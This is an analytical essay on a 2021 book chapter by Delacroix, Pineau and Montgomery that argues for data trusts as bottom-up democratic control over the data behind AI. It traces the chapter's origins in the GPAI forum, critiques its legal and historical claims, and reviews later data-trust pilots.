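# Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery on Data Governance and Democratic Control of AI

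## Where did the chapter come from, and what problem does it address?

In *Democratising the Digital Revolution* (2021), a 13-page book chapter, Sylvie Delacroix, Joelle Pineau and Jessica Montgomery argue that people who pool their rights over data can gain a collective say in how others use it, and so in how artificial intelligence (AI) develops. Their subject is data governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, share and use data, and for what. Machine learning systems get their abilities from data, much of it about people, so they expect data governance to shape AI. As a remedy, they favour data trusts, in which independent trustees manage people's pooled data or data rights for those people's benefit.

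### The authors

Delacroix is a legal scholar who writes on habit, ethics and how data-driven technology can weaken people's capacity to question how things are. In 2019 she held posts at the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. King's College London announced her move to a chair in digital law in *Professor Sylvie Delacroix appointed as inaugural Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law* (2024), and she now directs its Centre for Data Futures. According to the university's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, she developed the data trust framework with Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge.

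Pineau is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal. She later led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, and University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau* highlights her influence on reproducibility and open science. According to TIME's *Joëlle Pineau* (2026), she left Meta in 2025 to become chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to businesses, while keeping her McGill professorship. She already worked for Facebook at the time of the chapter, which came from a Paris forum whose committee list gives her affiliation as McGill University and Facebook. The authors cite American and British fines against Facebook as signs that regulators were becoming more assertive.

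Montgomery came from policy. She was a senior clerk in the House of Commons, then built up a programme on AI and society at the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences. By 2020 she was running a Cambridge programme on machine learning for science and, according to MyData's *Jessica Montgomery*, the Data Trusts Initiative, a project to work out what trustworthy data institutions would need. She now heads ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI mission. Delacroix co-chaired the Data Trusts Initiative, so two of the three authors had a professional commitment to data trusts, and the chapter reads more as a case for data trusts than as a neutral survey of options.

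### From a diplomatic statement to a book

A diplomatic initiative by Canada and France prompted the chapter. On 7 June 2018, ministers from the two countries signed the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), which called for an international study group on AI. The group would bring together experts from government, science, industry and civil society, work independently, and have a small permanent staff. Malik Ghallab, a French roboticist involved in the planning, said in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. By December 2018 the study group had become a proposed International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The draft mandate from the Prime Minister of Canada listed eight possible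 themes, starting with "Data Collection and Access" and "Data Control and Privacy".

By May 2019, seven more participants had shown interest in the panel, including Germany, India, Japan and the European Union, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The same release announced a forum in Paris that autumn, where experts would suggest what the panel should work on first. The G7 leaders took up the plan at their summit in Biarritz on 24 to 26 August 2019, and the panel became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Braunschweig and Ghallab (2021), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity*, write that the summit won the support of the G7 states, but at least two of them held back. A Japanese vice minister said in November 2019 that Japan had not joined the negotiations because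 the idea was still unclear, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). The United States at first refused to join because it feared for its technology firms, and joined only in late May 2020, as The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020) reported.

The Global Forum on AI for Humanity met in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. Ghallab, who organised it with Bertrand Braunschweig of the French computing institute Inria, counted nearly 450 participants from 24 countries and about 150 speakers, most of them academics. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists one of the plenary sessions as "Data governance: ethical, political & legal challenges".

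Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who attended, objected in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity* that the invitation-only event had left out most of the world. He found no speakers based in Africa or Latin America, and none from Asia apart from Japan. The only speakers he found from large technology companies were representatives of Thales and Siemens and two people with ties to Facebook's and Microsoft's laboratories, and he thought non-governmental organisations were under-represented. A panel on bias in AI was followed by a panel of seven men. The membership of the forum's programme committee supports his point about geography, since its members came from Europe, North America, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor, commented on Geist's post that she had known of the problem and stayed away because of it. Ghallab had said before Geist wrote that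 industry, civil society and government bodies were taking part, which is compatible with Geist's complaint that they were few. The criticism is relevant to the chapter because Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery ask who gets a voice in decisions about data, and the debate they were summarising took place among people whom a government had invited.

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020. In their joint statement (GPAI, 2020), they set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders included India, Mexico and Singapore, so the partnership's membership was somewhat broader than the forum's had been. By the time GPAI partnered with the OECD in July 2024, its 44 members included Brazil and Senegal.

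The organisers intended the forum and the resulting book as material for those working groups. According to Braunschweig and Ghallab, the organisers and moderators wrote the chapters, and chapters 2 to 10 each synthesise a plenary session. Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery wrote chapter 3, on the same subject as one of GPAI's four groups. They credit discussions among Paul Nemitz of the European Commission, Neil Lawrence, Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute (a British non-profit), and Lise Getoor, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery (2020) dated their draft 30 June 2020, two weeks after GPAI's launch. The book appeared on 7 February 2021.

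### How small disclosures add up

Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery compare current AI to the human immune system. They describe AI as detecting signals in large amounts of data and responding automatically, on narrow, well-defined prediction tasks. This description fits the systems of 2020 better than today's general-purpose models, but their argument depends only on the claim that AI relies on data.

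One person's data has little use by itself, but data about millions of people lets a company find patterns, build personal profiles and sell predictions, above all to advertisers. Companies with large collections can gain more from each addition, so early leaders pull ahead and a few companies come to hold most of the data. An individual has no bargaining power against such a company, because it loses almost nothing if one person leaves. This argument is the core of the diagnosis, but the authors offer little measurement to support it. Their one figure is that companies using data analytics have on average 5 to 6 per cent higher output and productivity. The figure suggests that data is valuable, but it doesn't show whether returns keep rising with scale, which the claim about concentration depends on.

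Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery sort the resulting harms by who suffers them. Individuals can lose control over sensitive facts that others infer from harmless ones. The chapter cites a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who used the Facebook "Likes" of some 58,000 volunteers to predict traits the volunteers had reported separately. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which about 85 per cent of the time. Groups suffer when systems reproduce existing inequality. Amit Datta and colleagues showed this in 2015 with automated browsers that posed as men or women looking for work. Google showed the "male" browsers an advertisement for highly paid jobs 1,852 times and the "female" ones 318 times. The experimenters could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or other bidders had caused the gap. The chapter's example of harm to society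 as a whole is the misuse of personal data to influence political debate, for which it cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

They add cumulative effects to this familiar list. Many automated systems act on a person at once, each using a little data to make a minor choice, such as which advertisement or news item to show. Some systems' outputs become inputs to others. No single disclosure or decision seems worth a complaint, but together they can build a detailed picture of someone's daily life and influence what that person sees and chooses. A legal system that responds only to a single identifiable, serious decision will miss this kind of harm.

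### Why the authors think consent fails

In European law, personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Consent is that person's free and informed agreement to a particular use of it. The authors object to the word "informed", because companies repurpose data and pass it on, and a person who accepts an app's terms has no practical way to follow where the data goes.

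Their evidence is *Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem* (2018), by Reuben Binns, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues. The researchers downloaded 959,000 apps from the American and British Google Play stores and searched their code for the web addresses of known tracking companies. About 90 per cent of the apps contained at least one such address, the median app contained ten, and 18 per cent contained more than twenty. Ownership of the trackers was concentrated, with those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, appearing in 88 per cent of apps and Facebook's in 43 per cent.

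The chapter rounds this to one app in five that "shared data with more than twenty third parties", which overstates the finding in two ways. An address in an app's code shows that the app can send data there, not that it does, and several addresses may belong to one company. Consent is still inadequate after both corrections, because a user who wanted to decide sensibly would have to find out which of ten or twenty addresses were active, who owned them and what the owners did with the data.

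Later measurements gave similar results, with one exception. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues (2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the European Union's new data protection law took effect, and found little change in the amount of tracking or in its concentration among a few large companies. The exception was the iPhone, where consent worked better once Apple made refusal the default and enforced it. In 2021 Apple began to block apps from reading the phone's advertising identifier unless the user had agreed to tracking in a standard prompt. Kollnig and colleagues (2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps in versions from before and after the change, and found that the block worked, although many apps still collected enough information about the device to recognise users by other means.

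### Why ownership and regulation do not satisfy them

The authors briefly reject the idea that giving people ownership of their data would solve the problem of companies taking it without real agreement. They write that ownership would probably not bring the control its supporters want, and call it "a poor response to the vulnerabilities that are at stake". They do not explain why, but their earlier argument supplies most of the reasons. Someone selling a single record, worth very little alone, would have no more bargaining power against a large company than before, and would have even less control after the sale. Personal data is also hard to divide between owners. Zheleva and Getoor showed in 2009 that one can often use the public profiles of a social network member's friends, and the groups the member joins, to infer what the member keeps private, so a person who refused every sale could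 still be exposed by what others sold.

The chapter discusses regulation more fully, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The GDPR imposes duties on data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to data subjects, the people whom the data is about. Data subjects can demand a copy of their data, have it erased in certain cases, and take it to another organisation (data portability). Controllers need a legal ground for everything they do with personal data, and consent is only one of six. Others include a contract and the controller's own "legitimate interests" where these outweigh the person's. The weakness of consent therefore affects only one part of the GDPR, and the authors are rather quick to treat it as a weakness of the whole regulation.

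They make four criticisms of such top-down regulation, meaning limits that legislators and regulators set for everyone. First, its drafters were thinking of decisions with a large effect on someone's life and did not foresee how small ones would add up. Second, it acts after the harm is done. Third, it can forbid bad uses of data but cannot by itself bring about good ones. Fourth, people who exercise their rights one at a time gain no say in what happens to data in general. Lawrence likewise wrote in the slides for *Data Governance for Ethical AI* (2021) that the GDPR "cannot by itself reverse the power-asymmetry" between controllers and subjects.

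In the first complaint, the authors place the early drafting of the GDPR in the 1990s, but the European Commission proposed it in January 2012 and the Union adopted it in 2016. The law of the 1990s was its predecessor, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The mistake matters little to the complaint, because the GDPR's special rule on automated decisions comes from an article of that directive and still covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The authors also cite "California's Data Freedom Act" as a law that copies the GDPR's principles. They almost certainly mean the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the state passed in 2018 and which took effect in January 2020.

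The second complaint is less fair. Since 2018 the law has required controllers to assess the risks of high-risk processing before they begin, and to build data protection into the design of their systems. These requirements are an attempt to prevent harm, though controllers may not carry them out well.

A defender of stronger regulation can also argue from the authors' own premises. If the danger lies in aggregation, and reaches people who never disclosed anything, then a remedy has to bind everyone who aggregates data. A statute does that, whereas a voluntary pool protects only its members, and the authors expect that few people would be interested in registering unless somebody promoted the idea. A law also doesn't have to work through individual rights. It can ban a practice outright or restrict the combining of data, which is the source of the power in question. The European Union has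 since moved in that direction. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros for breaching that rule. On this view, the GDPR's poor record on app tracking is a reason to write better rules and enforce them. The authors also never explain why a pool in which only members have a say should count as more democratic than top-down rules made by a legislature that everyone in the country can vote for.

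The defender of regulation has the stronger argument about preventing harm, but the authors' third and fourth complaints are more convincing. A law can allow hospitals to share records for research under certain conditions, but it cannot determine which projects a particular group of patients would want to support, and those patients may accept more or less risk than their neighbours. Someone still has to choose among the uses the law allows, and at present that is usually the data controller. The authors use the term "bottom-up data governance" for arrangements in which people join together to set terms for the use of their data. Such arrangements would move some of those choices to data subjects, but they might also need more legislation. The authors note that the GDPR lets people mandate someone else to exercise their data rights only in limited circumstances, and they leave open whether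 legislators must add to it before people can hand those rights to a trustee.

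## How would a data trust give people a say over their data?

Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery model the data trust on the land societies of 19th-century Britain. In their account, only landowners could vote and few people could afford land, so members of a society pooled their money, bought an estate and divided it, which gave each of them a vote. The authors expect pooled data to work in a similar way.

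### The land societies

The account describes the method correctly but simplifies the law. According to the Potteries local history site's *Freehold Land Societies*, after the Reform Act of 1832 a man could qualify to vote by owning a freehold worth at least 40 shillings or by occupying a house worth at least £10 a year. Tenants could therefore vote if their houses were valuable enough. The societies used the freehold rule, which gave a vote in county elections.

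James Taylor, a temperance campaigner, started the first freehold land society in Birmingham in 1847. J. Ewing Ritchie explained how the societies worked in an 1853 pamphlet, *Freehold Land Societies*. A member typically paid a shilling a week towards a £30 share. The society bought a large estate, added roads and drains, and sold plots to members at cost, usually drawing lots to decide who got the next one. A plot worth £50 often cost a member half that. By 1852 the movement reported 130 societies with 85,000 members, who had received 19,500 plots.

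The societies made modest political gains. Ritchie, a keen supporter, credited them with a Liberal's majority of 195 in Middlesex, but only about thirty Radical Liberals won English county seats in 1852. The Conservatives founded their own land society that year. Many members cared more about a sound investment or a house than about the vote, and Ritchie admitted that the societies would succeed or fail as investments.

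The analogy works for the economics of pooling. A society could buy land on better terms than any single member could get, and a data trust might likewise get better terms than any single user could.

The comparison with land societies works less well for politics. Parliament had already given the vote to men who owned freehold land worth 40 shillings a year, so a society only had to help each member reach that threshold. No law gives people a say over a company's use of data once they have collected enough of it. A land society also divided its estate among its members, and each man then voted as he liked (women could buy plots but could not vote), whereas members of a data trust leave their rights in the pool and a trustee makes the decisions. Finally, a landowner who sold an estate no longer had it, but a company that hands over a copy of someone's data usually keeps the original. Members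 of a data trust would gain bargaining power, which is less secure than a legal right to vote.

### From a mutual to a legal trust

The comparison comes from Neil Lawrence, who proposed data trusts in *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016), a Guardian opinion article. He was responding to a deal in which the Royal Free Hospital trust in London shared up to 1.6 million patients' data with Google DeepMind, an AI company. The patients had no direct say in the deal, and the hospital did not have to tell them about it. Lawrence suggested "a mutual organisation formed to manage data on its members' behalf", under conditions the members would set.

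In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence (2019) turned this suggestion into a legal design. They replaced the mutual with a trust in the strict legal sense, whose trustees must act for the people it is meant to benefit (the beneficiaries). Lawrence had earlier appealed to a form of data ownership, but they based the trust on the rights people already have under data protection law.

The chapter adopts this design and adds little to the mechanism. It does add a comparison with other institutions, a connection to AI policy and a request for government support. It covers how a trust would operate more briefly than the article does, and it deals with the main legal obstacle only in a reference note and a closing question.

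### One request, step by step

In an invented example, Nadia wears a fitness tracker that records her heart rate, sleep and running routes. The manufacturer holds the data, and a life insurer wants it.

Nadia first chooses a trust and places her data rights in it, including her rights to access, move and erase her data. This makes her both a settlor (someone who puts something into a trust) and a beneficiary. Trustees can exercise rights over data without holding it, so her data can stay with the manufacturer or in a store she controls.

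The terms of the trust set its aims and limits. Nadia's trust supports medical research and forbids any use that could raise a member's insurance premium. Other trusts might seek the highest payment for members' data, or refuse nearly all sharing.

The insurer asks the trustees for the heart-rate and sleep records of all 200,000 members, and offers a discount to the active ones. The trustees refuse, because the insurer could also use the records to charge inactive members more. Instead, they offer statistics on exercise and heart disease across the whole membership, provided that the insurer publishes its findings and does not use them to price individual policies. They also warn the manufacturer that if it passes on any records without their agreement, they will move the members' data to a competitor and demand that the manufacturer erase its copies. The manufacturer could ignore that threat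 from Nadia alone, but it has a reason to comply when it could lose 200,000 customers.

The trustees owe the members a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of undivided loyalty. They may take a fee, but a trustee who owned shares in the insurer would have a conflict of interest. Delacroix and Lawrence consider this duty much stricter than the ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. They write that if Nadia sued, the trustees would have to show that they had acted loyally and prudently, and a court could enforce the trust.

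Because they insist on loyalty, Delacroix and Lawrence also want trustees who are independent of the data companies. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, had proposed that the companies themselves accept limited fiduciary obligations to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company cannot be wholly loyal to its users while it tries to earn as much as possible from their data for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

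If Nadia dislikes the trustees' deal, she can take her data to another trust. But she cannot take back the statistics the insurer already has, and if her family shares some of the devices, someone has to work out which data is hers. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge this difficulty and leave each trust to devise its own exit procedure.

The process depends on data rights that work quickly and reliably. The GDPR gives companies a month to answer a request for access, but Delacroix and Lawrence expect trusts to need answers within milliseconds, from one computer to another. They cite a 2018 study in which Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten sent access requests to organisations and found that a substantial proportion did not comply with the law.

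### How other institutions compare

The chapter compares data trusts with public databanks, data cooperatives and contracts. A data cooperative is owned by its members, who pool their data under contract or company law. The table follows this comparison but adds that cooperatives normally give each member a vote, which the chapter does not mention.

| Institution | Safeguards | Members' influence | Purpose |
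|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Fiduciary duty to beneficiaries, with court supervision | Choosing and leaving a trust; votes or consultation if the terms provide them | Whatever the terms set, from research to income |
| Public databank | Accountability of the public body in charge | Little for individuals | Public services and other public benefits |
| Data cooperative | Its own rules, and contract or company law | Normally one vote each | A particular aim that members share |
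| Contract | The terms of the agreement | Individuals can usually only accept or refuse | A specific exchange or use of data |

Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery prefer trusts mainly for their safeguards, but they overstate the advantage over cooperatives. Directors of companies and cooperatives also have fiduciary duties, though they generally owe them to the organisation as a whole. A trustee owes them to the beneficiaries, so a member with a grievance has a more direct claim. That is a real advantage, but a cooperative offsets it by letting members choose who runs it.

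The chapter's low rating of public databanks on influence is fair. Britain's NHS Secure Data Environment network, for example, gives researchers access to health records, but institutions make the decisions without involving data subjects, according to the *Response to the UK Government Call for Evidence on Data Intermediaries*.

The authors also write that a data trust can protect people, benefit society and earn money from data at the same time, if its terms provide for this. In Nadia's case these aims conflict, since the insurer would pay far more for individual records than for statistics. The terms can set which aim comes first, but they cannot remove the conflict. Trust law also restricts the choice. A valid trust needs either identified beneficiaries or an exclusively charitable purpose, as the Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum's *Data Trusts* (2019) explains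 in its note of a workshop that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to organise. Trustees who serve identified members may therefore put the public's interests ahead of the members' only where the terms allow it.

### Loyalty is not obedience

A loyal trustee does not have to do what the members want. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts in 2020* describes such trusts as a way for people to appoint others to make decisions about their data, and contrasts them with tools that let people decide for themselves. In English law, beneficiaries generally cannot tell trustees how to use their discretion. They can end a trust if they are all adults, are together entitled to everything in it and agree unanimously, but 200,000 people will hardly ever do so.

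In the chapter, each trust decides how much its members participate, so voting and consultation are optional. According to Delacroix and Lawrence, a trust's terms could oblige trustees to consult and deliberate with members continuously, which would make it work much like a cooperative. Other trusts could involve members less, or adopt default principles from a government body. The only powers every member has are to choose a trust, leave it, or go to court if the trustees break their duties.

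Being able to leave a trust gives a member little say over its decisions. Nadia can leave once she learns of the deal, but she cannot stop it, and the trustees still act for the other 199,999 members. She also needs another trust with terms she prefers, and companies that will move and erase her data when she asks. Delacroix and Lawrence expect competition to help, because a trust whose terms suit many people will attract more members and so have more power over data controllers. Popular terms would then have more influence, a little as popular parties do in elections, but members of the largest trust would still have no control over its next decision.

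Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery have a good reason not to demand constant voting. Frequent ballots would bring back the problem they see in individual consent, since members would again have to judge every use of their data. Citizens don't instruct their members of parliament on every bill either, but they can vote them out. Members of a data trust could remove a trustee by majority vote only if the trust's terms said so. The land societies gave their members more control. Ritchie wrote that members elected their own officers, and that "vote by ballot and universal suffrage" were the rule. A data trust could copy them, for example by letting members elect trustees and vote on changes to its terms. The chapter would have a much stronger claim to be democratic if it had required something like this, because the design it describes guarantees people a loyal representative but no vote.

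Elections inside a trust would still leave out everyone who had not joined. Huq (2022), in *The Public Trust in Data*, proposed that American states and municipalities create "public trusts" to govern personal data. Residents who had never heard of data trusts would then have some influence through ordinary elections, though a government would also gain more control over their data. Delacroix and Lawrence also want some public control. They want legislation to limit what trusts can decide, and suggest that the law might require all trusts to share some kinds of health data.

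Genetic data also reveals facts about a person's relatives. For this kind of data, Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery suggest a family trust, in which someone places the data for the benefit of children or other relatives. They don't claim that this would settle every conflict over shared data.

### Would enough people join?

A trust's bargaining power depends on how many people join, so Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery concede a serious weakness when they say they expect few people to register without promotion. They attribute this to low public awareness of how organisations use data, and suggest measures "not dissimilar to pensions-related interventions" to explain people's data rights and make trusts better known.

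Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts could strengthen only people who already understand data, who are also the least vulnerable. One remedy would be to make large data controllers tell users that trusts exist. A stronger one would be to assign people who make no choice to a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries enrol workers in a pension unless they opt out. Both policies rest on the idea that people tend not to protect themselves against long-term risks they poorly understand. Delacroix and Lawrence call for great caution about this paternalism, and want easy opt-outs, frequent reminders and regular reviews of the default terms.

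Default enrolment would give data trusts enough members but make them less democratic. Trustees would negotiate for hundreds of thousands of people who had not chosen them or read the terms, which is close to the situation that data trusts are meant to correct. Default enrolment would also face a legal limit that pensions do not. Under the GDPR, silence or inactivity does not count as consent, so a default trustee could not assume that an unaware member had agreed to a new use of data. The trustee might still be useful for monitoring companies and objecting to abuses.

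### Can someone else hold or exercise data rights?

The design also depends on whether the law allows data, or rights over data, to be held in trust, and whether it allows a trustee to exercise a member's rights against a company.

Chris Reed and the law firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons concluded in a 2019 report for the Open Data Institute that data is not property in the sense that trust law requires. Data is unlike land, because many people can hold the same data at once and it is hard to stop any of them from using it.

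Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust always consists of rights. A trustee who looks after a bank account, for example, holds only a right to demand payment from the bank. The trust lawyer Robert Chambers, whom they quote, wrote that "almost any right can be held in trust". English courts have even accepted a trust over contracts that the parties could not transfer. But a Canadian court found a licence to practise dentistry unsuitable for a trust because it was inseparable from the dentist. Delacroix and Lawrence see data rights as quite different from such a licence, but the two are more alike than they allow, because European law grants data rights to a particular person in order to protect that person.

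Lau, Penner and Wong (2020) support them in *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts*, finding the traditional trust "a perfectly sensible vehicle" for managing data, especially combined datasets. This finding strengthens the case for a trust that holds its members' data more than for one that holds only their GDPR rights. American law is less settled, because courts and legislators there have not agreed on whether data is property.

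The second question concerns the GDPR's limited provision for mandates. Article 80(1) lets people mandate certain non-profit bodies to complain to a regulator for them, to take a regulator or a company to court and, where national law allows, to claim compensation. It does not mention the rights of access, portability and erasure, which a data trust would use every day. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that people could not yet mandate a third party to exercise those rights, and that legislators would have to change this. They thought a national law could make the change without breaching European law, since companies' obligations would stay much the same.

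Even with a mandate, trustees would have only the powers that their members had. The right to portability in Article 20 covers data that a person has provided, actively or passively, and that a company processes by automated means under consent or a contract. Nadia's trustees could move her heart-rate record, but probably not a fitness score that the manufacturer had calculated from it. Erasure, under Article 17, would work fairly well for Nadia if the manufacturer relied on her consent, because she could withdraw it. A credit reference agency, however, relies on its own legitimate interests and can often refuse erasure on that ground. Portability does not apply to it at all. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that trusts could still use people's right to information to make these agencies more transparent, but that is a much weaker power.

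In 2021 critics worried that Recital 24 of the European Union's draft Data Governance Act would stop people from delegating their GDPR rights. The Data Trusts Initiative's *Response to the consultation on the Data Governance Act* answered that a data trust "need not require the transfer of rights", and that members could keep the ability to withdraw them. In 2022 Delacroix went further than she had in 2019. *Intermediating data rights exercises*, which she wrote with Giannopoulou, Ausloos and colleagues, argues that people can already mandate others to exercise their data rights, even though the GDPR does not expressly provide for it. The paper argues that existing civil law contains most of what such mandates need, but that institutional safeguards are also necessary because people are vulnerable to the intermediaries who act for them as well as to data controllers.

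The later argument is more convincing, since Article 80(1) can list some mandates without forbidding others. That argument makes data trusts easier to set up, but it also weakens the chapter's case for them. If a mandate is enough, a cooperative or a company can obtain one too, and trust law becomes one of several sources of safeguards. Members who keep their rights can also deal with companies without their trustees. The insurer in the example could offer Nadia a discount through its own app and, if she accepted, ask her for the records that the trustees had refused to share. Each member who shared records this way would weaken the trustees' bargaining position, but a trust that stopped members from acting for themselves would take away some of the control it was meant to give them.

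In 2026, five years after the chapter appeared, the UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* reported that legal ambiguities, among other problems, still had to be resolved before organisations such as data trusts could work better in the UK.

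## How was the chapter received, and what happened when data trusts were tried?

Few scholars have cited the chapter, and no one appears to have published a detailed critique of it. Crossref, a registry of academic publications, listed six citing works in November 2025. The free preprint that Delacroix and colleagues posted in November 2020 had 362 downloads by July 2026, and 1,500 people had viewed its abstract.

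In their introduction to the book, Braunschweig and Ghallab say the chapter discusses how "bottom-up empowerment structures and top-down rules" depend on each other, and they mention data trusts only at the end. Their summary is more even-handed than the chapter, which devotes much more space to the limits of regulation than to the regulation a data trust would need. ML@CL, Neil Lawrence's research group at Cambridge, lists the chapter among the publications related to its data trusts project.

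Discussions of data trusts usually refer to the 2019 article by Delacroix and Lawrence. Element AI, a Canadian company, examined their bottom-up approach in a white paper. In March 2021, the UK's AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, published a report that treated data trusts as one of three legal mechanisms, alongside cooperatives and corporate or contractual models. The University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts* credits the concept to Delacroix and Lawrence. Objections to data trusts in general are therefore poor evidence of how readers received the chapter.

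### What earlier policy reports meant by a trust

The chapter cites three official documents as signs that data trusts had "gained traction". All three used the term, but none called for a trust under trust law.

Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti wrote the first, a 2017 review for the British government on how to expand the country's AI industry. They wanted to make it easier for organisations that hold data to share it with those that build AI. They said their trusts would not be legal entities or institutions, only sets of relationships within a reusable framework. The parties would be data holders and data users, with no role for the people the data was about.

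The second was a Canadian government paper on privacy reform, released with the country's Digital Charter in 2019. It raised the possibility that organisations could use de-identified information without consent if a data trust managed it. This could give people more say or less, depending on who runs the trust, but Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery do not discuss this.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission came closest to their purpose. In 2019 it recommended research into data trust schemes that would help individuals control their data without overburdening them. The schemes it described ranged from simple privacy dashboards to services that manage a person's consents. However, German law has no general equivalent of the English trust, and the closest German arrangement, the *Treuhand*, is based mainly on contract.

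Governments were interested, as the chapter says, but in several different things. The Open Data Institute's three British pilots in 2019 also varied, covering food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city data in Greenwich. According to *Data trusts at the Service of Society* (2021), the food waste pilot, with the non-profit WRAP, tested its model for three months. The pilots explored whether organisations would share data through an independent steward, and did not put people's data rights under a trustee. The chapter cites the institute's report on them only for examples of data access agreements.

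### GPAI looks for working data trusts

GPAI's working group on data governance took up the idea in 2021. Lawrence, who had first proposed data trusts, led the project with Seongtak Oh of South Korea's National Information Society Agency. They commissioned the Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, to find out what existed.

GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* presents the results of a survey conducted between August and October 2021. The 45 respondents were building or running data trusts and similar projects, or worked on related questions. The working group defined a data trust much as the chapter does and attributed six functions to it. Respondents typically said their projects delivered four or five of these. Many projects offered a platform for pooling data, with safeguards and some oversight of its use.

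The trustee's role proved hard to put into practice. This gap is more serious than one would guess from "four or five out of six", because the chapter's whole case for trusts over other institutions depends on the trustee's loyalty. A project that pools data under good safeguards but has no working trustee is, in the chapter's terms, closer to a cooperative or a contract. The finding is fairly credible, since Lawrence and the Open Data Institute had strong reason to hope for a better result. The respondents' general optimism about data trusts is weaker evidence, because most of them worked in the field.

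The GPAI report's case studies include Driver's Seat, which let American ride-hailing drivers pool data about their work; MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data; and Open Humans, which lets people share personal data with researchers. GPAI presents them as real examples of bottom-up data stewardship, but acknowledges that such initiatives can succeed without following its definition of a data trust. Interest in data trusts themselves was concentrated in Europe and North America.

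In *Creating real-world data trusts*, a post about the findings, the working group announced further research on how trusts could support climate action and promised projects throughout 2022 to help establish them. Since GPAI's partnership with the OECD began in 2024, members of both have worked together on AI policy under the GPAI name.

### Three pilots

The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix co-chaired and Montgomery ran, tried to go beyond surveys by piloting data trusts. With money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, it announced two pilots in March 2022 and added a third later that year. Gardner (2022) described the first two for the University of Cambridge.

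The Brixham Data Trust was for the residents of a small fishing town in Devon. Its leaders, the architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, wanted residents to decide together how to use local data, for example to improve public places, health and the environment. Of the pilots, this came closest to the chapter's picture of a community that gains a voice. It was also unusual in that residents' individual data rights would cover only part of the information about the town, because that information comes from many sources and much of it is not about any one person.

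The Born in Scotland Data Trust was attached to a study that follows Scottish children from before birth. Jessica Bell, a law scholar at the University of Warwick, led it with Rebecca Reynolds of the University of Edinburgh and Ann Hagell of the Association for Young People's Health. They set out to explore how participants, including young people, could take part in decisions about health, administrative and social data. A trust is attractive here because a baby cannot consent and may disagree with its mother's choices fifteen years later. The University of Warwick's *Born in Scotland Data Trust* describes the aims and partners but reports no results. Bell has since argued that charity law is a suitable framework for managing data for public benefit, which was also the conclusion of the third pilot.

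### What patients wanted from a GP data trust

The third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, has published the most. It arose from a failed government programme. In May 2021 NHS Digital, then the body in charge of England's health data, announced that it would collect patients' records from general practitioners (GPs) for research and planning. It would replace names with codes and assume consent unless a patient opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and NHS Digital paused the programme. Devaney (2023), who led the pilot at the University of Manchester, put the total withholding their NHS data at three million people. Opt-out rates ranged from 4 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire to 7 per cent in London, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out.

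The episode is the best real evidence for the chapter's claim that people have power over data when they act together. It is awkward evidence for data trusts, though, because the million people had no trustee, shared terms or organisation that spoke for all of them. They had an easy way to refuse and a public body that needed their records. But they could only refuse, whereas a trust might have negotiated for them over which research they would accept.

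*Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) describes the Manchester team's methods. NHS Digital had kept no central list of people who opted out, so the team recruited through social media, the local press and its own contacts. It received survey responses from 184 patients and 86 GPs, and interviewed 18 people: ten patients, two GPs or practice managers, and six researchers, campaigners and others. It also held two online focus groups with 22 participants in all, about half of whom had opted out or would have done.

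Participants generally liked the idea of medical research on their data but distrusted how the government had gone about it. One compared the programme to "a thief coming into the house". They worried about private companies profiting from NHS records and about creeping privatisation. They wanted to know what the research had achieved and for the benefits to return to the NHS. Most viewed a data trust favourably, and some wanted patients to make up most of its board, but others feared "a compliant board of trustees" or another isolated store of data.

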